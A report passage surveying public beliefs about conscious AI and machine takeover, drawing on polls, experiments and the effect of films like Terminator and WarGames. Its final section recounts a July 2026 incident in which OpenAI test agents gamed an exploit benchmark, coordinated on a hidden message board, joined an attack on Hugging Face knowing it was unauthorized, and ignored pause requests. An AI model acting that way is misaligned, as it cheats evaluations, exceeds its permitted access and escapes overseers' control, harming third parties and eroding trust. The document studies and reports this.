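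Some respondents raised the loss of control themselves. One wrote that "we might lose control of our lives if AI takes over", and did not suggest that the machine would have to feel anything first. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021) reports a July 2019 survey in which Kelley, Yang and colleagues asked 10,005 people in eight countries what feelings they associated with AI. They sorted the answers under 92 labels, including "AI takes over", then merged most of the labels into the four broad feelings of the title. This is a reasonable way to compare countries, but it hides how many people were thinking of a takeover.

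American figures come mainly from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, began in 2021. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* that in the 2023 survey about 48 per cent of US adults agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and about 57 per cent agreed that humanity can control powerful AI.

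These figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so unless very different numbers of people answered the two questions, some people must have agreed with both. Their answers could still be consistent, because someone can believe that humanity is able to control AI but will fail to do so through greed or carelessness. They may also have pictured extinction without an AI takeover, for example if a terrorist used AI to design a disease.

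These answers are a few years old. Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026) mentions that the institute ran another wave of the survey in 2025 but gives no results. Even that wave came before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which put Skynet back in the headlines and may have changed many people's answers about control.

### Belief in conscious AI

The next wave of the AIMS survey, in November and December 2024, polled a nationally representative sample of 1,099 US adults (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). Seventeen per cent believed that sentient robots or AIs already exist, 45 per cent said they do not, and 38 per cent were not sure. Asked whether sentient AI is *possible*, 35 per cent said yes, 25 per cent said no and 40 per cent were not sure.

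The share who believe that sentient AI exists has hardly changed from the nearly 19 per cent that Anthis and colleagues found in 2023. The large number of undecided people is more striking. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) states that many people think AI could never be conscious. A quarter of this sample holds that view, but even more are undecided.

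Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis put the same questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies and supplies many of the participants in this field. Only 11 per cent believed that sentient AI exists, and the group as a whole saw less risk in AI than the national sample did. In the Prolific group, 64 per cent had talked with a robot or an AI, against 29 per cent of the national sample. The two groups also differed in education, politics and religion, and the researchers could not explain the gap in views by any of the differences they had measured. The results therefore do not show that familiarity makes people calmer and more sceptical.

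That comparison matters for the most detailed survey on AI consciousness, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), because its public sample also came from Prolific. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published in leading AI venues the same questions. In most questions they avoided "conscious" and "sentient" and asked about subjective experience, which they defined as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view", including perceiving and feeling. This is close to this report's definition of consciousness.

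They asked for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. The table gives each group's median answer, so half the group gave a higher figure and half a lower one.

| Probability that… | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| AI had subjective experience in 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| AI will have it by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| AI will have it by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| AI will never have it | 25% | 10% |

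The public and the researchers differ less than one might expect. Both think it unlikely that AI is conscious now and more likely than not that it will be by the end of the century. The public is the more sceptical about whether it will ever happen. So people who expect conscious machines are not simply ignorant of how computers work, because many of those who build AI expect them as well. (Only about 6 per cent of the researchers who received an invitation took part, and those with an interest in the subject may have been more likely to finish.)

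Other studies seem to find much wider belief in conscious AI. In the research that Comșa reviews, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) found that most Americans they surveyed saw some possibility that large language models are conscious. Scott and colleagues (2023) found that most users attributed at least some consciousness to a language model, a voice assistant and a robot vacuum cleaner.

These results are more consistent with the lower ones than they seem. A researcher who counts anyone allowing some possibility of conscious AI as a believer will include a person who puts the chance at 5 per cent. If the Sentience Institute asked that same person whether sentient AI exists, she would probably say no. It could therefore be accurate to report both that most people think chatbots might be conscious and that fewer than one in five think they are.

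The word "sentient" also makes survey answers hard to interpret. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, asked Americans what they understood by it. People mentioned feeling and awareness, but also thinking. Another group ranked the abilities that go with sentience, putting pain, pleasure and moods near the top but also including free will, self-awareness and human-like intelligence. Someone who says that sentient AI exists may therefore mean only that the machine seems very clever. The answers to Dreksler and colleagues are easier to interpret because everyone had read a definition.

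### Does the public think consciousness makes AI dangerous?

Respondents to that survey rated how far they agreed that AI systems with subjective experience are more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, a statement close to the belief behind the awakening plot. Among the public, 59 per cent agreed and 14 per cent disagreed, compared with 46 and 25 per cent of the researchers. Each person saw only seven of fourteen statements on the subject, so roughly half of each sample answered this one.

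This is the best evidence here that many people connect a machine's mind with danger. Members of the public who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by more than four to one. The connection was also common among researchers, many of whom must know the argument that the danger depends on a machine's competence, not on whether it is conscious.

Still, the statement doesn't mention control, and a person could agree with it for several reasons. She might think that a conscious machine would want to survive or take revenge, as in the films, or that people would hesitate to switch it off, as Bengio and Elmoznino worry. Or she might assume that it would be more capable.

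The assumption about capability is common. Dreksler and colleagues also asked which tasks an AI without subjective experience could do as well as a human. Most of the public thought it would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no task on the list for which most researchers thought so. Someone who believes that a machine has to feel to judge a court case well will naturally expect a feeling machine to be more capable, and therefore more dangerous in the wrong circumstances. Russell's thought experiment leaves open this possibility, which does not require the machine to have a will to survive. This expectation may also explain part of the gap between the 59 per cent and the 46 per cent.

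Neither group agreed on whether a conscious AI would behave more morally towards people. Most respondents wanted such an AI to answer for its actions and treat others well, but they gave the least support to giving it autonomy, political rights such as voting, or a right to electricity and maintenance. People who can imagine a conscious machine apparently want it to have duties without much power. Fernandez and colleagues discuss the risk of people losing power to AI, both in a society that believes its AI is conscious and in one that does not.

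People can support a ban on sentient AI without fearing it. In the 2024 wave of the AIMS survey, 66 per cent of those in the national sample who gave an opinion wanted to ban its development. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 41 per cent of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, compared with 17 per cent of the researchers. A person might support a ban because she fears that the machine would turn on us, that we would be cruel to it, or because she thinks building it is a waste of money. Dreksler and colleagues say they cannot separate concern for people from concern for AI in their results.

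### Agency and experience

Researchers can learn more from experiments than from surveys, because they can change one thing about a machine and see how people's reactions change. Most of the relevant experiments build on a 2007 study of mind perception by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner.

About two thousand people compared thirteen characters online, two at a time. The characters included a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. For each pair, participants said which character was more capable of something, such as feeling pain or exercising self-control. The researchers asked about eighteen mental capacities, which fell largely into two groups based on the answers. One group, which they called *experience*, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness. The other, *agency*, included self-control, memory, planning and thought.

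People thought that the baby had a great deal of experience and hardly any agency, and that God had a great deal of agency and hardly any experience. They thought the robot had some agency and very little experience, which is also how Čapek's factory manager describes his robots. A person who sees machines this way already believes they have some of the agency that a takeover requires, and would be surprised only if a machine turned out to have feelings.

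The division into two is useful but not certain. According to Pauketat and colleagues, other studies have found a single dimension of mind, or three, with agency split into thinking and planning. One robot also cannot represent every machine. Ladak and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, compared 14 AIs with 12 other entities because people may judge a companion chatbot differently from a self-driving car. A respondent asked about "AI" has to choose which kind to think about.

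### What makes people uneasy, and what makes them feel threatened

In a 2012 study, Kurt Gray and Wegner showed people a short film of a robot, either from the front, where they could see its human-like face, or from behind, where they could see its wiring. Those who saw the face felt more uneasy, and their unease went with how much the robot seemed able to feel, but had little to do with how much it seemed able to plan and act. In another experiment, the researchers gave different people different descriptions of a powerful computer. People found it more unnerving when they read that it could feel than when they read that it could plan and control itself.

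In 2017 Stein and Ohler showed 92 people a virtual reality scene in which two digital characters had an emotional, sympathetic conversation. Everyone saw the same recording, but some believed that humans were controlling the characters and others believed that a computer was. Participants also differed in whether they believed the characters were following a script or acting on their own. The scene was eeriest for people who thought they were watching artificial intelligences acting on their own.

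People often cite this experiment as evidence that emotional machines are unsettling. It supports that reading, but it doesn't show how much the emotion contributed, because the emotion was the same in every version and the characters never discussed a neutral topic such as the weather. The researchers varied only who or what controlled the characters and whether that controller had a script, so autonomy also contributed to the eeriness.

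Złotowski and colleagues studied *threat* in the same year. They showed people films of robots and described the robots as either autonomous, meaning they could disregard human commands, or not autonomous. According to Pauketat and colleagues' summary, people who thought the robots were autonomous saw more danger to human safety and resources, and to human identity and uniqueness. They were also more willing to halt robotics research.

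Perceived feeling therefore seems to produce unease, and perceived autonomy a sense of threat. These reactions are different, since people can find a wax figure eerie without expecting harm from it, or feel threatened by a runaway lorry without finding it eerie. The sense of threat is more relevant to takeover, but it is unsurprising that Złotowski and colleagues found one, because a machine that can disregard commands is already partly out of control.

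### An assistant called Corion

The studies of unease and the studies of threat used different machines and different questions, so their results are hard to compare directly. Pauketat and colleagues varied feeling and autonomy within one set of experiments, with 2,702 Americans recruited through Prolific. They invented an AI assistant, Corion, that does calculations and finds and summarises information.

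In their first experiment, 254 people each read one of two descriptions. In one, Corion cannot turn itself on and does nothing until somebody gives it a task. In the other, it turns itself on when a breeze cools the room, drops its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat. In the second experiment, 256 people read descriptions of what Corion feels. One group read that it notices nothing when the breeze comes, and another that it feels intense pleasure and stays contented for a long time afterwards.

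Everyone then read about an afternoon at work in which the boss blames Corion for a mistake and makes it work overtime while its colleagues stop. Afterwards they rated Corion's mind, how harmful AI in general might be, and whether governments should ban advanced AI. The table shows how much each description raised the average rating.

| Average increase in… | When people read that Corion is autonomous | When people read that Corion feels |
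|---|---|---|
| Perceived autonomy (0 to 100) | 63 | 37 |
| Perceived sentience (0 to 100) | 30 | 63 |
| Perceived harm from AI (1 to 7) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Support for bans (1 to 7) | 0.2 (could be chance) | 0.6 |

Participants who read only about Corion's feelings also concluded, without being told, that it was much more independent. This assumed independence may explain their sense of harm, and therefore why feeling appeared to frighten people as much as autonomy did.

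A rough calculation shows how much of the result this could explain. In the autonomy experiment, perceived harm rose by about half a point as perceived autonomy rose by 63 points. If only autonomy mattered and the effect were proportional, the 37-point rise in perceived autonomy in the feeling experiment would add slightly less than 0.3 points of perceived harm. The observed increase was 0.5, so feeling may have had an effect of its own. But the true increase could plausibly have been anything from 0.1 to 0.9, which includes 0.3.

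Participants who read that Corion had feelings also read that it "has unlimited sensing capacities", while the version without feelings couldn't sense anything. A machine that can sense everything would be very good for spying, as the characters in *Eagle Eye* discover, so people might reasonably worry about it whether or not it has feelings.

In the later experiments, participants read that Corion had autonomy alone, feelings alone, both or neither. This is a better test, because people who read that Corion feels but cannot act independently are less likely to assume that it can. Across all four experiments, autonomy made people feel more threatened than sentience did, and the effect of sentience on threat was inconsistent. Sentience had the larger effect on people's moral concern for AI, which it increased.

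The experiments suggest that many people accept part of the awakening plot's argument. They assume that a machine with feelings also has a will and sets its own goals, and they worry mostly about the will. The 59 per cent who told Dreksler and colleagues that AI with subjective experience is more dangerous may have made the same assumption, since nobody told them that a conscious AI could be passive.

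Emotion may still matter when combined with thought. Pauketat and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people found an AI with both more frightening than an AI with only one. That would fit AM and Skynet, which have both. The effects in the Corion experiments are real but modest, at half a point on a seven-point scale, and many Americans were already worried about AI without being given a description of a machine. In the 2021 wave of the AIMS survey, 65 per cent thought that AI may harm future generations.

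### What a direct test would need

Pauketat and colleagues come close to testing the belief behind the awakening plot, because they measured perceived sentience, perceived autonomy and fear of AI in the same people. But they asked about harm in general, which could mean lost jobs or bad medical advice as easily as a takeover. Corion also has no access to power grids or missiles, so even participants who believed it was conscious, independent and badly treated had little reason to think about it taking control.

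The AIMS survey asked the same people whether sentient AI exists and what they thought about extinction and control, and had them rate large language models for both self-awareness and power-seeking. Averages cannot show whether the people who gave high ratings for one also gave high ratings for the other, but individual answers can, and the Sentience Institute makes its data available to download. Pauketat and Ladak's *World Making for a Future with Sentient AI* used mind perception and perceived threat from this survey to explain people's forecasts about the future of AI, but did not set out to test whether one leads to the other.

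Even if people who rated AI highly for self-awareness also rated it highly for power-seeking, they might not see a connection between the two. Someone who overestimates what AI can do will probably rate it highly for both, and for most other things on the list.

An experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could describe a computer that already runs a country's power supply, and tell one group that it has become conscious and another that it has become much better at its job. They would tell a third group that both had happened, and a fourth that nothing had changed. They would then ask everyone how likely the computer would be to refuse if its owners tried to take back control of the power supply.

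## Whether the stories express public beliefs or shape them

Most of the Americans Dreksler and colleagues surveyed thought that a machine with experiences would be more dangerous than one without, and *Terminator 2* tells a story to the same effect. Film-makers may have put on screen what their audiences already thought, or audiences may have learned it at the cinema. People often make both claims when they say that films "reflect and shape" public fears, but the two need different evidence. Ticket sales might help to show that a film expressed a common belief. Showing that it caused one requires comparing people who saw it with similar people who did not.

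A third possibility is that the stories and the public's beliefs both come from experience with people. Most people have met someone who fights back when threatened, so a screenwriter and a member of the public could independently conclude that a machine with a mind would do the same.

### Do films express what audiences believe?

*Terminator 2* cost roughly 100 million dollars to make, and studios don't spend that much on a story they expect audiences to reject. The script is better evidence than the budget. The robot's account of Skynet's awakening takes a few seconds, and nobody in the film asks why a self-aware computer should mind being unplugged. If Skynet had started the war for a less familiar reason, the script would have needed another scene to explain it. James Cameron and his co-writer, William Wisher, evidently expected the audience to understand Skynet's motive without an explanation.

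Audiences can follow a story without believing its premise, as they do when silver bullets kill werewolves in a film. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020. Of those who rated the *Terminator* films, 35 per cent called their AI realistic and 49 per cent unrealistic. For *The Matrix* the figures were 29 and 51 per cent. The two series have together earned well over three billion dollars, so a film about a machine takeover can evidently succeed without convincing most people who have an opinion on its realism.

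Very few people write these films, and their reasons may have nothing to do with public opinion. Cameron has said that *The Terminator* began with a fever dream he had in Rome, in which a metal skeleton dragged itself out of a fire. He came up with Skynet later to explain the skeleton. Later directors kept Skynet because it had become a valuable property, so the sequels mostly repeat Cameron's solution to his own plot problem. Other writers face a similar problem, since a villain needs a motive, and a machine with a mind can have one. If they all solve it the same way, the result will look like a shared belief even if none of them holds it.

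If films closely reflected public belief, they would change when it did. Murphy and Fisher both found that the portrayal of AI stayed much the same for decades. In that time computers moved from government laboratories into people's pockets, and the public's ideas about them probably changed more than the films did.

The best-known films come to mind less readily than critics suppose. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 US adults in March 2020 for the first thing they thought of when they thought about AI (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). Eleven per cent mentioned science fiction. Robots were mentioned by 554 people, but only 35, fewer than 2 per cent, named the *Terminator* films or Skynet.

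Films are therefore decent evidence of what an audience will accept without explanation, and poor evidence of what it expects to happen.

### Good stories and probable ones

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning those that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, Nick Bostrom suggested that fiction might distort people's expectations because they judge how likely a future is partly by how good a story it makes. He called this the *good-story bias*. As an example, he asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly died out, with no warning and nobody to replace it. Such a film would be dull because there would be no fight. Someone with this bias will overrate catastrophes that have a hero and a villain and underrate the boring ones.

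A 1982 experiment suggests that even professionals are prone to something similar. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher figures, although both events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to believe.

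A machine cannot be more likely to become conscious and take over than to take over at all. Yet audiences may well find the longer version more plausible, because it includes a motive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, made a related complaint in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He wrote that when he raised the subject of advanced AI, people replied more than half the time with the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. But an author chooses every event in a story, so a film is not evidence of how real AI will behave. People would rarely cite a film as proof, but they may still start from it and adjust, supposing that real AI will be like Skynet but less hostile.

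Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless people stop building it, so he was objecting to using fiction as evidence, not to the conclusion. Someone who dismissed the danger because it appears in films would also be treating fiction as evidence.

Both writers assume that stories affect people's estimates, and neither measured by how much.

### Studies of viewers

Ideally, researchers would randomly assign thousands of people to watch either takeover films or other films for several years, then ask them about AI. Nobody has done this. Researchers have instead given people brief reminders of films, or compared people who watch a lot of science fiction with those who watch little.

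Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence research centre, quotes Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, who was struck by how much the *Terminator* films influence the debate over these weapons. He wondered whether people would fear them if James Cameron had never made the films.

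Two political scientists, Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, tested part of this idea and summarised the results in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which hit science fiction films and series they had seen, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half the sample answered the questions about films first, so that the films would be fresh in their minds. Carpenter and Young also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" affected the answers.

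Neither the phrase nor the reminder made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, but the reminder strengthened opposition only among the most devoted fans.

The study randomized who got the reminder but not who had watched the films, so the link between viewing and opposition is only a correlation. People who distrust military machines may simply enjoy films in which such machines lose. The reminder's effect on fans is better evidence of influence, and it is plausible because nobody can be reminded of a film they haven't seen. However, an effect that appears in a small part of the sample but not in the whole is more likely to be due to chance. The study could also have missed a small overall effect. With about 500 people in each half, a study like this would miss a shift of five percentage points in a yes-or-no answer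 about two times in three.

Carpenter concludes that campaigners are expressing a fear people already have. When she and Young asked people for their reasons, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or practical objections. That is somewhat reassuring, but people don't always know where their objections came from. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, Carpenter adds that most of the science fiction imagery in this debate came from journalists and bloggers, not the campaign groups.

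Brewer and colleagues questioned 1,205 of their respondents again about six months later. How often people watched science fiction predicted neither their support for AI in March nor any change in it by the autumn. People who followed technology news became slightly more supportive of AI.

Science fiction mattered only in combination with another factor. The table shows the support for AI that the researchers' statistical model predicts for the second survey.

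| | Doesn't watch science fiction | Watches it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Never follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows it regularly | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Never talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talks about it regularly | 2.48 | 1.77 |

The same viewing habit was associated with warmer attitudes toward AI among people who followed the news and much cooler ones among people who talked about technology with friends and family. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly favourable to AI, made fiction's friendly machines more credible, while conversation tended to focus on the menacing ones. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody recorded the conversations. Together, the three combinations the researchers tested explained less than one additional per cent of the variation in people's attitudes.

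Surveying the same people more than once gives stronger evidence that stories shape beliefs than surveying them once, because it can show that the viewing came before the change in belief. But something else, such as a person's job, could still affect both what they watch and what they believe.

Nader and colleagues found no sign that people learn from entertainment to expect an AI takeover. Respondents who said they got their information about AI from films, television and games were no more likely than others to think that AI could take over the world. People's beliefs did vary with how realistic they thought entertainment's portrayal of AI was. Among those who thought it realistic, 42 per cent said they could have an affectionate relationship with an AI, against 15 per cent of those who thought it unrealistic. But someone who can already imagine loving a machine will naturally find *Her*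 realistic, so the belief may well have come first.

The corresponding figures for a takeover are 24 and 19 per cent. Nader and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant (p = .005), but the four counts they publish for it give a p-value of about .19, so a gap this large would often arise by chance. Their calculation may have included respondents who were undecided about realism, but the link in the published counts is too weak to rely on.

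Another of their results bears directly on awakening plots. They gave respondents a list of abilities and asked which of them AI can have. "Take over the world" got 228 ticks, and "feel emotions" got 87. Even if everyone who ticked emotions also ticked takeover, at least 141 of the 228 thought that AI could take over but did not say it could feel. If these people got their fear from films, they left out the machine's inner life on the way. (Self-awareness was not on the list, so some of them may have had that in mind.)

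Remembering particular fictional robots seems to matter little to how people view real ones. Banks (2020), in *Optimus Primed*, asked 410 US adults what a robot is, had them name as many fictional robots as they could, and then showed them a video of a real humanoid robot called Ray. The number of characters people remembered predicted neither their idea of a robot nor their opinion of Ray. Judging by the published statistics, these two tests used only 49 of the 410 participants, so they could easily have missed a real effect. In a larger part of the sample, people who remembered good, sympathetic characters trusted Ray a little more and were more inclined to think he had feelings. The connection accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation, and it could simply reflect a general liking for robots, fictional and real.

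Frightening stories about a technology can even coexist with enthusiasm for it. The television series *Black Mirror* has several times shown mind uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, being used to imprison or torture people. Yet when 1,015 US adults were surveyed about the technology in February 2024, frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely to want it developed. Support for developing it, measured from 0 to 4, was about a quarter of a point higher for each step up a four-step scale of viewing frequency. Viewers who became absorbed in the stories were also slightly more likely to expect mind uploading to happen.

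Experiments that expose people to media portrayals have found small effects. In one that Brewer and colleagues describe, people saw pictures of AI, including menacing film machines such as Skynet and Ultron, next to a text that presented AI either as progress or as a danger. The pictures made no difference by themselves. Support was lowest when a menacing picture accompanied the text about danger, and highest when a friendly one accompanied the text about progress. Stein and Banks found that many of people's beliefs about robots persisted after they saw robots in the media, though pleasant or unpleasant encounters on screen slightly changed how people thought of humanoid robots and how much distance they wanted from them. Real machines may influence attitudes more than fictional ones. Küster et al. (2020), in *I saw it on YouTube*, report that exposure to advanced robots significantly influenced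 attitudes toward future AI.

These experiments measured what people thought soon after seeing a picture or a clip. The belief that films shape a culture is about a much slower effect, which is hard to detect by comparing viewers because almost everyone has been exposed to the stories. Even someone who has never watched *The Terminator* knows what a headline about Skynet means. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out in 1985 that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, studies comparing individuals would make lung cancer look like an inherited disease. Takeover stories might similarly have raised everyone's fear of AI by the same amount without these studies detecting it, but nobody has shown that they did.

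### Two presidents and two films

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on Saturday 4 June 1983. Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016) that at a White House meeting about missiles and arms control the following Wednesday, Reagan described the plot and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which set a policy for protecting government computers and communications and gave the National Security Agency a leading role.

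Evidence that a film influenced policy is rarely this strong. The president asked his question within days, and it was plainly about the film. Kaplan traces the official studies that led from the question to the directive. The Pentagon had already opened a computer security centre in 1981, so a similar directive might have come anyway, but probably later.

Reagan avoided Yudkowsky's fallacy by taking a question from the film to someone who could find out the answer. The film's writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, were also well informed. They had consulted Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation engineer who had warned in 1967 that computers sharing communication lines were open to intruders. His warning reached the president through the film in 1983.

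Reagan's directive deals with interception and unauthorised access, so it covers the part of *WarGames* in which the boy breaks into the military computer. The film's other danger is that the computer continues the game after the boy stops playing, and Reagan issued no directive about that.

The evidence for the second episode is a single remark by Bruce Reed, Joe Biden's deputy chief of staff. Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and Reed told the Associated Press that the president had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* at Camp David. If Biden hadn't been concerned about AI before the film, Reed said, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

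According to Reed, Biden had other reasons to worry, having seen fake pictures of himself and his dog and heard software that can copy a voice from three seconds of speech. The White House had published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022. On 21 July 2023, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, it announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies and said it was already working on an executive order.

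The order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests, and it told officials to prepare guidance on labelling content made by AI. Among the dangerous abilities it lists is evading human control by deception. That describes the Entity rather well, but AI researchers had been discussing the same danger for years. Nothing in the order concerns consciousness. (Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.)

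The film may have made Biden's concern more vivid, and it gave his staff an anecdote, but the order would probably have looked much the same if he had watched something else that weekend. Journalists and historians are prone to Bostrom's bias too, and a president unnerved by a Tom Cruise film makes a better story than months of drafting, so there is reason to be careful with both episodes.

Neither episode shows that films influence the public, because most viewers, unlike a president, have no general or staff to ask whether the plot is possible. In both cases, officials acted on something a machine or an intruder could do in the story, such as break into a network or fake a voice.

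### Whether the dominant stories distort the debate

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report written with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence after four workshops, gives the best-known case for worrying about these stories. It starts from the premise that hundreds of years of stories have led most people to imagine AI as an intelligence with a body and superhuman powers. On this view, people who expect a humanoid robot will worry about a revolt and overlook a program that decides who gets a loan.

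People do associate AI with robots, which came up more than anything else when Brewer and colleagues asked people what AI made them think of. It is less certain that this association comes from stories, because car factories have real robots. Findings by Nader and colleagues give some support to the worry that films distract people from AI's ordinary harms. Among people who thought entertainment showed AI realistically, 45 per cent said that AI could run surveillance on people, compared with 59 per cent of those who thought it unrealistic. For replacing human jobs, the figures were 54 and 69 per cent. Films could produce these gaps by drawing attention away from such harms, but the gaps could also arise because people who know about the harms find the films silly.

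In reply, *Uncertainties and Ambivalence Surrounding AI* (2022) suggests that stories about machines dominating humanity may also serve as a warning. *WarGames* did this for computer security. According to Nader and colleagues' summary of the Royal Society's report, many people believe that worry about nuclear energy helped to make the technology safer, and that similar pressure on AI developers could be useful. But the report also warns that general distrust can damage the credibility of experts, as it has with climate change.

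These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a story can be right about a danger and wrong about its cause. *Terminator 2* could do some good if it leads an official to take machine takeover seriously, as it may. But if he also accepts the film's explanation, he will watch for signs of self-awareness in computers and feel safe as long as he sees none. An official who had learned from *WarGames* would be better prepared for Skynet, because he would ask who can dial in, what the computer is trying to achieve, and whether anyone can stop it without setting off the missiles.

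Some experts would like different stories. In the summer of 2020, researchers interviewed 25 scholars from fields including computing, literature and the social sciences about which stories dominate discussion of AI and which are missing. The scholars complained that in the common stories, AI either solves every problem or destroys everything. One of them sorted Hollywood's machines into Pinocchios, such as Data, who want to be human, and Terminators. The same scholar proposed testing a story by replacing "AI" with "software" and seeing whether it still makes sense. *WarGames* passes easily, but "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" fails because the software would have to hate people for 109 years.

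The scholars thought that stories about what people might want from AI in their daily lives were missing, and that more kinds of people should tell them. Their views are useful, but they are AI researchers' opinions about the public, and the interviews did not measure how any story affects its audience. Some of their judgements have also dated. One scholar doubted that the greatest risk lay in artificial general intelligence, which vivid thought experiments make easy to talk about. That is harder to say with confidence since the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

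A few of the missing stories exist in print. Forster wrote about a committee that no longer understands its own equipment, and Asimov wrote about computers that quietly arrange for their critics to lose their jobs. Film-makers have mostly avoided such plots, perhaps because films about undramatic problems, such as construction delays, are hard to sell.

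## Real AI systems compared with the fictional takeover

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began undramatically. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and some of the test questions had no answer.

### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI ran the models as *agents*, which are copies of a model that each work through a long task using software tools, without a person approving each step. OpenAI meant to keep each agent on its own virtual computer, with no internet connection and no contact with the others. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent passed a task by breaking into a target program and retrieving a piece of data known as a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

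Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a colleague from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found a shared system where they could leave one another messages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those on the board were a small minority, though many of the others may never have found it.

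Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they got the flags. They broke into Hugging Face to look for records of other runs of the test. Wijk and colleagues judge that they did this more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal answers. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, which it calls "a primary driver". On both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test. The attack could not have helped them, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check they expected.

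Words such as "worried" and "concluded" are shorthand here for what the agents did and what they wrote in their *chain of thought*, the running notes a model produces as it works.

Wijk and colleagues found in these notes that agents had recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical, and had joined anyway, partly from a general inclination to help their "peers". One agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and added, "Yet goal solution." This finding corrected an account published a month earlier, in July, by Fortune (2026), which said the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was only completing a task. A few agents refused to take part, but of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

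The investigators had six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine, and they studied little outside the week of 7 to 13 July. They relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They describe these agents as often unreliable, so their counts are approximate.

### Beside the awakening plot

| Feature | *Terminator 2* | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
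| Trigger | Skynet becomes self-aware | Agents get stuck on test tasks, many of them impossible |
| Motive | To avoid being switched off | To pass the test |
| Means | Missiles that people had put under its command | Security weaknesses, and messages between agents |
| Number of machines | One | About 1,200 on the message board, about 700 in the attack |
| Human response | Officials panic and try to pull the plug | Staff miss early warnings, then stop the tests and cut off access |
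| Outcome | Nuclear war | Agents obtain limited private data and lose their access |

The real case had no single turning point like 2:14 a.m., when Skynet becomes self-aware. OpenAI traces the first message from one agent to others to 12 May, during training, and the first unapproved internet access to 26 May. The behaviour then became more common over several weeks. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July. "Skynet Day", 22 July, therefore marks the news that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Hugging Face had shut them out more than a week earlier.

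The agents' motive also fits badly with the premise that a machine will fight to survive. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing, because the results would help the other agents. Others recruited agents with little time left and pressed them to take the risk. This behavior is closer to how Ted treats his fellow prisoners in Ellison's story than to how Skynet treats its operators.

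The stories were more accurate about what machines can do. P-1 teaches itself to break into other people's computers, which was one of the more fanciful parts of the plot in the 1970s. OpenAI's agents found and combined previously unknown weaknesses, divided the work among themselves and kept going for days. But they were much less orderly than Colossus and Guardian. Agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause, and the central coordinators vanished on 12 July, when many runs ended at once for reasons the investigators could not establish.

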